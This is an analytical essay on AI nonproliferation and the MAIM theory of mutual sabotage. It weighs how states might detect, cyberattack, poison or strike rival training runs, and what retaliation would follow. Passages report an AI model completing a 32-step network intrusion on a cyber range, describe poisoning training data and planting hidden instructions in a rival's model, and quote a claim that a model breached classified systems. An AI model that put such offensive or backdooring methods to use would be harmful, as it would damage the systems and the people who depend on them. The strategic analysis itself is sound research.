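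The Soviet record supports them only in part. Moscow built a radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. American satellites found it in 1983, well before it was finished, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Unlike the biological weapons laboratories, the radar was enormous and had a recognisable purpose. A cluster of 100,000 chips is nearly as conspicuous as the radar, but it is about as hard to tell what the cluster is computing as what a laboratory is producing.

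Without a treaty, a government determined to cheat could still run a secret project, and inspectors would have less access to its sites. But Dodge and Hochberg warn that under a treaty, the honest side would slow down while the other side cheated. They would rather deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud services, and move as fast as possible. Export controls shrink even a secret project that nobody has found, but they don't prove that no such project exists, and smuggling weakens them.

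The two governments are far from adopting either proposal. After President Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had set up a channel for AI incidents and a series of talks, with the next exchange due by November. As of early October, neither seems to have announced any arrangement for declaring training runs or inspecting chips. The incident channel resembles the exchange of warnings that Daley has in mind, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other reports.

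### What an unconvinced enforcer might do

An enforcer that can't get reassurance may attack the wrong place. Suppose that exactly one of the 633 large data centres that Hanso counted in China is training a forbidden model, and that the enforcer's analysts have an 80% chance of flagging it and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. On average, they will flag 0.8 guilty sites and 6.3 innocent ones. If the enforcer attacked every flagged site, it would hit about eight innocent data centres for each guilty one, even though it was right that a secret project existed.

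In August 1998 the United States destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, believing it was linked to the production of nerve gas. The main public evidence was a chemical in a soil sample. The United States never proved the link, and Sudan lost one of its main sources of medicine. Unlike a nuclear power, Sudan was in no position to retaliate.

Better AI could reduce such mistakes. If the analysts wrongly flagged only one innocent site in 1,000, slightly more than half of the flagged sites would host forbidden work. A leader could hope for this improvement only where it can observe a difference between the traces left by forbidden and permitted work.

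An unconvinced enforcer could instead demand more access and threaten to attack if the rival refuses. That might work against a government that has no secret project and can safely reveal its other secrets. A government that can't safely reveal them would have to choose between exposing its defences and looking guilty. If it believes the enforcer will attack whether or not it has a secret project, it also loses a reason not to start one.

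## Once a training run is found, can it be stopped, and for how long?

A state that has found a forbidden training run can probably interrupt it, even if the rival's AI is as good as its own. Preventing the rival from ever finishing is harder. The rival's other chips, its engineers and a saved copy of the half-trained model can all survive the loss of a data centre. The delay could range from a week to two years, depending on which of these survive.

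### What does each method require?

| Method | What the enforcer needs | Where the advantage comes from | Probable effect on a run under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off supplies | Control over chips, memory or equipment that the rival cannot make | Trade and diplomacy | None at first, because installed chips keep working |
| Covert sabotage | An insider, a compromised supplier or a hidden way into the network | Intelligence work, with some help from AI | Lost days or weeks, more if equipment breaks |
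| Open cyberattack | Intruders who are better than the rival's defenders | Cyber operations, and increasingly AI | Days or weeks offline, more if equipment breaks |
| Physical attack | The site's location, and weapons that can reach it | Ordinary military reach | Months offline, or permanent loss of the site |

Cutting off supplies matters most after an attack, when the rival wants to replace what it has lost. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the supply of top AI hardware is fragile enough that a powerful state could interrupt it for months or even years. Hendrycks co-proposed MAIM, the standoff based on mutual sabotage. The United States has this power over China because American companies design the best chips and its allies make much of the machinery for producing them. It would keep this power even if its AI models were no better than China's.

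Covert sabotage depends on access, which an intelligence service may spend years acquiring. A larger training run may be no harder to sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes research in which the number of poisoned examples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. But developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that they can restore the last good copy once they notice interference. The saboteur would then need another way in while the staff watched for further attempts.

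### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

Physical attack is the method with the best recent evidence. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in early 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March its drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm. Another drone came down near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. AWS said the strikes caused structural damage, cut power and led to water damage from putting out fires (Fortune, 2026).

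AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", so that if one fails the others can keep running. Two of the three zones in the UAE went offline at the same time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre failures, considers the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

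The sites have been slow to recover. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*). In mid-September it notified customers that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, at least ten months after the first strike.

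Iran is far behind the United States in AI, but that made no difference to this attack, which required drones and knowledge of where the buildings were. A site deep inside China would be much harder to reach and far more dangerous to attack, but the enforcer would still rely more on aircraft and missiles than on better AI.

The length of the outage is weaker evidence, because Bahrain suffered further damage in April and Amazon had little reason to hurry expensive equipment into buildings that Iran might hit again. A government that believed its survival depended on a data centre would probably repair it faster.

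The strikes did much less harm to AWS's customers than to its buildings. After the first strike, AWS began advising customers in its Bahrain region to move their work elsewhere. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that most had done so before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable. Others restored their work from backups. A developer could likewise move a training run or restore it from a backup if it had enough suitable chips elsewhere.

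### How exposed are other sites?

American data centres may be just as fragile. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a November 2024 tour of an AI data centre that cost about $2 billion, with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. (Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security.) One operator thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, given the necessary parts. The site's head of security told the visitors that repairs would take a year, or "six months at least".

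These estimates come from two people at one site, and the published report redacts the method, so outsiders cannot check the estimates. Harris and Harris also want the government to spend heavily on securing AI, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. They say simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so this weakness might not last once owners took the threat seriously.

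*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026, University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories) maps how chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers combine to produce a country's AI capability, which can help an enforcer choose which part of a rival's programme to attack. Each country tries to increase its own supply of these inputs and can try to reduce its rival's. The inputs take different lengths of time to expand, and growth stops when any one runs short. An enforcer therefore gains little by destroying something the rival has in abundance. If the rival has spare chips but waits years for a grid connection, losing a substation will hurt it more than losing a building full of chips. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without a numerical simulation, so it can't show how long a particular attack would delay a project.

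### How much would better AI help?

A lead in model capability would probably help most with cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one range, "The Last Ones", in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and includes surveying the network, stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The model gets standard hacking tools and can read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

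In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Developers have released stronger models since then, so AI may now be able to succeed more often.

Even a perfect score would not show that a model could stop a defended military project. AISI cautioned that the range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The range's designers also made sure there was a route to the database, whereas a secret project may have no connection to outside networks. Stealing data from a database is also a different task from disabling thousands of machines, which is what the enforcer wants to do.

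Small improvements in defence can make a large difference to an attack with this many steps. If the attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of 32 steps, independently of the others, it has a 72% chance of completing them all. If defenders reduce the chance per step to 95%, its chance of completing the attack falls to 19%. A model that fails on a test range can start again, but a failed attempt against a real project may reveal the way in and lead the defenders to close it.

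MIRI also argues that one attack is unlikely to work on all of the rival's chips, which may be of several kinds and belong to different organisations. If some machines begin to fail, staff can cut the power to the rest. By MIRI's account, even the Stuxnet worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach. AI agents might reach more of the chips by studying many networks at once and adapting the attack to each. This would help the leader substantially, but only temporarily if the rival could use its own AI to find and repair the same weaknesses.

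In the forum discussion of *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, where Hendrycks introduced MAIM, one commenter argued that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks. That is a fair expectation for attacks that only corrupt software, though the effects of attacks that damage machinery can last longer. The enforcer would have to repeat a software-only attack many times against a 145-day run.

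### How long would the rival need to recover?

Reconstitution time depends on how soon the rival can find other chips to train on and how much finished work it has lost. In the earlier example, the run needs 100,000 chips for 145 days. Suppose an attack wrecks the site on day 100. Developers regularly save the state of a run so that a hardware failure doesn't erase all their progress. If the rival has a day-old copy elsewhere, 46 days of training remain.

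| What the rival has left | Training resumes after | Delay to the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| A recent copy and another site of the same size | 1 week | 8 days |
| A recent copy and a site half the size | 1 week | 8 weeks |
| Another site of the same size, but no copy | 1 week | 15 weeks |
| A recent copy and a site it can repair | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
| A recent copy, but no usable site | 20 months | 20 months |
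| No copy and no usable site | 20 months | 23 months |

The week for switching sites is an assumption. The repair time is the security chief's estimate in Harris and Harris, and the 20 months is the time Huawei took at Horinger from clearing the land to opening the first building. A rival in a hurry could build faster. xAI says it took 122 days to get the first 100,000 GPUs running at Colossus, in a disused factory. However, it already had the chips and brought in its own generators.

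Equipment shortages could slow recovery. Harris and Harris report that many critical data centre components are on back-order for several years, although they think special government powers could shorten the wait considerably. China makes many of these components, so it could probably replace damaged power and cooling equipment sooner than the United States could. Lost chips would be harder for China to replace, because it cannot freely buy the best ones and makes comparatively few of its own. An American enforcer would therefore gain more from destroying Chinese chips than the transformers that power them, if US export controls held.

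A replacement site also has to be able to cool the chips. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and owners would have to rebuild many older data centres to run them, according to Help Net Security. But the rival may not need a full replacement. If better algorithms cut the computing requirement to a third each year, then after 20 months about 16,000 chips could do the work of the original 100,000, and the rival would have little reason to wait for a site of the old size.

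Repeated attacks don't by themselves stop a training run, because the rival keeps the progress it makes between them. Suppose the enforcer takes 30 days to find and wreck each new site, and the rival loses a day's work and spends a week moving after each attack. The rival would finish the 145-day run at its fifth site after 177 days, so four successful attacks would have delayed it by about a month.

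Using five sites this way would take up to 500,000 chips, about 18% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Some of those are abroad, and few Chinese sites hold 100,000 chips, so the rival would have to use smaller sites and accept longer delays. It would also have to take the chips from companies already using them. A small country with a single large data centre would have no such reserve, and one attack could hold it back for a year or more.

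MIRI reports a similar pattern from tabletop exercises in which people play the governments and laboratories of the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed AI development but never halted it. The author acknowledges that the sample is small. MIRI concludes that governments should act much earlier, by limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres.

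A delay can still be useful. If the leader keeps working while its rival spends six months on repairs, its lead in model capability may grow by up to six months. The leader could use that time to strengthen its defences or negotiate. But if the danger is a system that nobody can control, the delay only postpones it, unless somebody uses the time to make such systems safer.

### Would it help to build underground?

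Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a rival could easily protect itself. They argue that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and that protecting a project would make it less competitive. One estimate is that building underground takes three to five times as long, which would turn Horinger's 20 months into five to eight years. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a run that needed 100,000 chips when the digging began would need only about 400 after five years.

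Others think a determined state would pay for hardened sites. Another commenter in the same forum discussion expected any country that wanted to build superintelligence first to put its computers deep underground and disconnect them from outside networks. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney also expect that a sufficiently motivated military project might use hardened sites. The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant construction for a planned AI complex, though it has not committed to it. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* says this would add to the cost of an already expensive project. If a government will consider that expense for a largely commercial project, a government that feared for its survival would probably go further.

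Building underground protects the chips better than it protects the training run, because some of the power and cooling equipment still has to reach the surface. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that disabling transformers, generators or cooling systems can take a large computing cluster offline. An enforcer could interrupt the run this way, but the chips would survive, and a rival that had stored spare equipment might be training again within weeks. Few states have weapons that can penetrate deep bunkers and destroy the chips themselves.

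Building underground also takes years, and an enforcer that noticed the work would have to decide whether to act before the rival finished. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to leave their AI projects exposed, because rivals could see hardening as a drastic escalation.

Backups cost far less than tunnels. To resume training, a developer needs the weights and the training program's running records. For a model with a trillion weights, these might total about 15 terabytes, which fits on a handful of disks. In the example, a recent copy saves about 100 days of work. The copy has to be stored far enough from the training site to survive the same attack, as some of Amazon's customers discovered. But each additional copy gives foreign spies another chance to steal the model.

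Spreading the run across many sites protects it further. With a method such as DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model, so an attack on one site can't erase it. If the rival divides its 100,000 chips equally among 20 sites, losing one removes about 5% of its computing power, and the enforcer would have to destroy ten to cut that power in half. But by the earlier estimate, the run would take about 260 days instead of 145, which would give the enforcer more time to find the sites.

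## If sabotage is cheap, can the follower use it as well as the leader?

An attacker can interrupt a training run with drones, bribed staff or stolen passwords, whether or not it leads in AI. If sabotage is cheap, enforcing nonproliferation needs little or no lead in model capability, which supports the claim that it needs a smaller lead than military dominance does. But the follower can use the same methods, so a leader that bans dangerous AI abroad while building it at home has to protect its own data centres as well as attack the rival's.

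*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on this exposure. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would also be in danger. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they could do so because it depends on huge, visible data centres. Any government can see this, so each should expect rivals to disable its bid for a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

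They want to deter only some AI development, and they worry most about an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research rather than research in which AI assists people.

*Superintelligence Strategy* reserves the word "nonproliferation" for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, and uses "deterrence" when the other party is a great power. In its terms, a leader that forbade China to build what the leader itself was building would be making the kind of bid for monopoly that MAIM should deter.

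### Who gains when both sides can sabotage?

Suppose the leader and the follower each have one dangerous project, and each tries to stop the other's. If the two attempts are independent, their chances of success determine the probability of each outcome as follows.

| Leader's chance of stopping the follower | Follower's chance of stopping the leader | Only the leader finishes | Neither finishes | Only the follower finishes | Both finish |
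|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 4% | 16% | 64% |
| 80% | 80% | 16% | 64% | 16% | 4% |
| 80% | 20% | 64% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Making sabotage easier for both sides doesn't make a one-sided ban more likely to succeed. The ban succeeds 16% of the time in each of the first two rows, while the most likely outcome changes from both projects finishing to neither finishing. To enforce a one-sided ban, the leader has to be much better at stopping the follower than the follower is at stopping the leader.

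Compute could give the leader some of that advantage. In the earlier example, a developer with a spare site of the same size lost eight days to an attack, while one whose spare site was half the size lost eight weeks. American companies have far more chips than Chinese companies, so an exchange of attacks might widen the American lead by about seven weeks. That would help in a race, but the Chinese project would still finish.

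A better hacking model could also help the leader, if the leader repaired its own systems before the follower had a similar model. The leader may have a lot to repair. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours.

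The follower has advantages too. If a certain level of capability triggers the attacks, the leader will reach it first and become the first target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, summarising their argument in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, consider how Washington might respond if Beijing were ahead. Spying may also be easier for China than for the United States. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points to lax security at Western laboratories and the Chinese government's greater freedom to watch its own citizens. However, Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

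Some of the follower's options don't require it to break anything. It can steal the leader's weights. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article called this arguably a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap. The follower can also plant hidden instructions in the leader's model, or claim to have done so. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the claim alone might stop the United States from trusting its own AI with military work.

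The leader must also worry about states that are far behind. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects, because Russia cannot otherwise compete. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that such a state might prefer preventive war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

### One-sided, mutual and joint enforcement

A leader that stops others while continuing its own work needs the largest lead. It must be ahead in security, spare computing power and the tools of sabotage, and it must stay ahead for as long as the ban lasts. It may also provoke the escalation it most wants to avoid. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and there is no obvious reason to expect more patience from China if the roles were reversed.

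If the follower is willing to use missiles, the leader also has to protect its data centres from them. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find, and reliably defending them against a nuclear power would take much of the missile shield that Pimpale lists among the requirements for a disarming strike. So against a determined nuclear rival, the lead needed for one-sided enforcement moves towards the lead needed for military dominance. It stays smaller only as long as the rival chooses not to use missiles.

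Under mutual denial, neither side builds the dangerous system. Neither needs a lead in AI, but both need intelligence and sabotage good enough to detect and stop the other's attempts. *Against racing to AGI* favours this kind of deterrence partly because it slows both sides instead of speeding them up, as a race does. But a large lead could undermine it if the leader's AI protected its laboratories so well that the follower could no longer spy on or sabotage them. The follower could then threaten only missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable.

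Security therefore has to keep AI from spreading to non-state actors while leaving states able to watch and sabotage each other's projects, as Barnett and Scher write. Delaney suggests that a government that prefers MAIM to racing should not pursue level 5, the highest standard of cybersecurity. He also suggests that it build data centres in remote places, away from critical infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It isn't clear that the right level of security exists or would last. A laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter is presumably also easier for a skilled criminal group to enter, so mutual denial makes nonproliferation, in the paper's sense, harder.

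In joint enforcement, the main powers accept a ban themselves and impose it on everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed this in a 2023 op-ed for TIME. According to MIRI, he wanted the signatories to be willing to destroy an outsider's "rogue datacenter by airstrike". In June 2026, Persuasion argued for an international prohibition on the grounds that nobody knows how to control AI vastly smarter than people.

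The members need no lead over one another, but together they need an advantage over any outsider. The United States, its allies and China would have an enormous advantage in chips, money and armed force. Their lead in model capability would shrink as outsiders caught up to the level where the members had stopped, but that lead would matter less, since they could cut off chips or bomb a building without it. A nuclear-armed outsider such as Russia would be harder to stop. The members would also have to show each other that none of them was cheating.

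### How likely is the follower to succeed?

Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, has quantified the argument. He assumes the United States leads and China sabotages, and he breaks MAIM into three premises.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
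| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

The chance that all three hold is 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 25%.

By losing nearly all its power, he means that the Communist Party falls or that China stops being a great power. The evidence on whether Beijing expects this is mixed. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual contest, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. More recently, according to *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, China's state security minister wrote that American AI poses serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. That warning falls well short of expecting China to lose nearly all its power.

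China might fear the worst and still not act, because it is afraid of American retaliation or believes it could keep up by copying American models. The possible actions Delaney lists range from cyberattacks to high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States, and he thinks the milder ones are much more likely. His third premise depends on what China offers in return. Americans might accept a slowdown that bound both countries, but American leaders might dismiss China's threats as a bluff, because China did little after many of its past "final warnings".

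The same numbers give a 42% chance that China expects disaster and delays American AI by six months. In 40% of those cases, the United States doesn't back down. That leaves about a 17% chance of the most dangerous outcome, in which China has seriously damaged American AI projects and the United States continues anyway.

The 25% is one researcher's judgment. Raising each of the probabilities behind it by ten percentage points gives 39%, while lowering each by ten gives 15%. The probabilities also depend on one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back. The second premise is also defined in a way that leaves out what would be MAIM's greatest success, which is deterring Washington from racing at all. If Washington never raced because it expected sabotage, China would have no need to attack, so there would be no attack to cause a delay.

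Delaney doesn't estimate how long the arrangement would last. He treats whether it would be good as a separate question, which depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one values a future shared with China. His figure is for a follower restraining the leader. The chance that a leader could restrain a follower would need its own estimate, with different premises about each side's ability to see, reach and hurt the other.

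### Can governments see what they are supposed to stop?

Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks chips and data centres are unreliable signs of AI progress because new algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised. A government might miss the next breakthrough of that kind. Or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Each side also knows the other may strike on such evidence, which gives both a reason to strike first.

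Michael Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller had reached a similar conclusion. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is convincing only if governments would attack each other's projects without MAIM. Delaney's estimates imply a 58% chance that China would not carry out attacks that caused a six-month delay. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would justify a war. If he is right, a declared policy of attacking AI projects could create a new danger. If progress is sudden, Hendrycks and Khoja have the better case, because frightened governments might attack without agreed signals to restrain them.

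Critics also doubt that anyone can draw a usable red line. MIRI objects that fully automated research is about the latest signal a government could choose, since a decisive advantage might soon follow. A developer could also approach that line gradually, automating slightly more of its research each month. And a model that looked harmless at the end of training could become more capable when its developer gave it better tools.

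Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. The United States has never defined exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would lead to a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the grid.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can work without a precise limit. But everyone would know if the American grid went down, whereas automated research in a foreign data centre may look like any other computing. Being vague about the response doesn't help a government detect that research. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to detect it through inspections, which the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept. MIRI calls this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish research that it can't detect without the inspections. The government could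 threaten other targets until the rival opened its laboratories, but that would be much broader and more dangerous coercion. MIRI prefers limits on chips and data centres, which would give outsiders more to observe.

### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed out that a state which halts its programme gives up the same thing that it would lose to sabotage. It may as well carry on and hope. Let *G* be the gain from finishing, *C* the cost of a failed attempt and *p* the chance that sabotage stops the project. If halting counts as zero, carrying on makes sense when

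(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *C*, or *p* < *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*)

If finishing the project is worth 100 units to a country and failure wastes 10, the threat of sabotage deters it only when sabotage has at least a 91% chance of stopping the project. If the attackers would also do 90 units of damage to the rest of the country, a 50% chance is enough. MIRI similarly argues that the threat of mere delay is a weak deterrent when the prize is so large, so attackers would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI as well. Leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner than this calculation implies, as MIRI concedes, but frightened ones might gamble.

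Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and might choose less risky methods to avoid attack. If it rejected every offer to negotiate, others would at least know its intentions. This is a reasonable case for using MAIM to delay dangerous projects, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only to hold them off for some years, but a government that wants to enforce a ban needs the projects to stop.

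Critics disagree about what a credible threat requires. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker would need less than that to interrupt a single training run, which may depend on one site, but much closer to that to stop a programme that could move its work elsewhere. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

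Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target of sabotage can also make threats. In 2018 the first Trump administration indicated that it might respond with nuclear weapons to a cyberattack that did enough damage. The United States could therefore reject MAIM, harden and conceal its projects, and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement on its limits.

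They also list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and find that MAIM clearly or possibly lacks every one. The features include an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and weapons that were almost certain to get through. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is strongest on this point, because MAIM relies on stopping a project before it finishes, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on punishing an attack after it happens. Sabotage can therefore ruin a training run whether or not its owner knows who did it.

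However, they also want early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A warning works only if the rival knows who sent it and why, so an attacker that stays anonymous to avoid retaliation can't send one. They compare MAIM to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States could identify itself at far less risk than it would run by openly attacking a data centre in China.

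## What retaliation would enforcement provoke?

A nuclear-armed rival's retaliation would depend largely on how the enforcer had attacked. The possible attacks on an AI project form an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to missile strikes. Each step up tends to do more damage and is harder for the target to ignore.

### From spying to missiles

Governments expect rivals to spy on them and mostly punish the spies rather than the states that sent them. In 2015 the United States discovered that Chinese hackers had taken personnel records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency, and it never openly retaliated. China was harsher with agents on its own soil, killing or imprisoning well over a dozen CIA informants, according to a 2017 *New York Times* report. A state that caught someone spying on a training run would probably make arrests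 and tighten security. The tighter security might hurt the enforcer most, because sabotage depends on the same access as spying.

Covert sabotage provokes no retaliation if the target blames an accident, but a target that discovers the sabotage may respond in kind against someone easier to reach. Two years after the discovery of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, hackers wiped about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and American officials blamed Iran. China could respond to the sabotage of a training run by attacking an American laboratory or a cloud company in an allied country.

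A cyberattack is harder for the target to ignore when everyone knows about it. Even so, Iran did not openly retaliate in June 2019, when American newspapers reported that US Cyber Command had disabled military computers in Iran after Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump had called off an air strike, so the cyberattack was the milder choice. China has more means to retaliate than Iran. American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies, apparently so they could disrupt them in a crisis.

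American missile strikes on the Chinese mainland would have no close precedent. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Beijing suspended military contacts, let crowds stone the American embassy and eventually accepted compensation. But Washington called that attack a mistake, and China was much weaker then. India's missile strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 may be a better guide. India fired at nine sites that it linked to militants and described its aims as limited, yet within four days the two countries were attacking each other's air bases. They then agreed to a ceasefire, and neither used nuclear weapons.

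China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, but it could retaliate against a missile strike in other ways. It could fire conventional missiles at American bases in Japan or Guam, or stop exporting rare earths, as it partly did in 2025, when shortages halted some car production lines abroad. It could also blockade Taiwan, where Nvidia gets most of its advanced chips made. A blockade would hurt China too, but it would disrupt the chip supply behind the American lead in compute.

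### How safe are cyberattacks?

Most research suggests that cyberattacks rarely lead to war. Lonergan argues in *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* that secrecy and deniability give leaders time to cool down. Governments also hesitate to damage a network they have access to because they would lose the intelligence it provides. Attacks that affect military systems, especially those that control nuclear weapons, are more likely to lead to war.

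A 2019 Atlantic Council brief went further, claiming that cyber operations have tended to give great powers a way out of escalation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which reviewed the evidence, notes that the brief relied on its authors' own study of rival states and on other people's simulations and surveys.

In one such survey, reported on the politics blog The Monkey Cage (2018), researchers presented a crisis to 800 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. About 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose an offensive response. In the accompanying games, players representing China preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other governments. These results are reassuring about a single incident, but less so about a campaign. If each of five attacks independently had an 18% chance of provoking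 an offensive response, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. The respondents also didn't face the stakes that national leaders would.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has studied people closer to real decisions. Her article for the Council on Foreign Relations compares six American military war games held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, the players launched cyberattacks only after conventional weapons had caused destruction. They were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to attack a network, and they repeatedly gave fear of escalation as the reason. They evidently did not consider cyberattack a minor escalation. Yet Schneider says in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that players who are attacked respond completely differently to cyberattacks than to physical ones.

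*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a nuclear war game with 580 players. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own system was vulnerable. The vulnerable teams did not rush to use their nuclear weapons, though they were more inclined to automate them or delegate the authority to launch. The teams with the cyber weapon posed the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. If real governments behave like these players, a leading country with much better cyber tools may be more tempted to escalate than its victim.

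All this evidence comes from a period when cyberattacks did limited damage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* observes that no cyberattack has ever disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, attributes the limited damage partly to a shortage of experts, which AI agents could relieve. If he is right, future attacks will do more damage, and their victims may retaliate more readily than the governments and players in these studies did.

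Public evidence about crises over AI itself is much thinner. MIRI's tabletop exercises were too few to provide a rate of escalation.

### When is enforcement worth the retaliation?

The earlier rule for when an attack makes sense ignored smaller harms. With those included, an attack on a rival's AI project is rational only if

chance of success × harm averted > chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation

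An attack that merely delays the project averts less harm than one that stops it, since the enforcer gains only the value of the delay. The harm from retaliation stays the same even if the attack fails, because a rival can still retaliate.

Suppose a general war would do 1,000 units of harm, and the rival's project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster just as bad. Stopping the project then averts 100 units of harm on average. This table divides retaliation into a limited response and a general war, and its other numbers are also invented.

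| Attack | Expected benefit | Expected cost of limited retaliation | Expected cost of general war | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 20% × 100 = 20 | 30% × 10 = 3 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 | +12 |
| Open cyberattack | 30% × 100 = 30 | 60% × 20 = 12 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | −2 |
| Missile strike | 60% × 100 = 60 | 70% × 50 = 35 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 | −75 |
| Missile strike by a state with much stronger armed forces | 60% × 100 = 60 | 40% × 50 = 20 | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | +20 |

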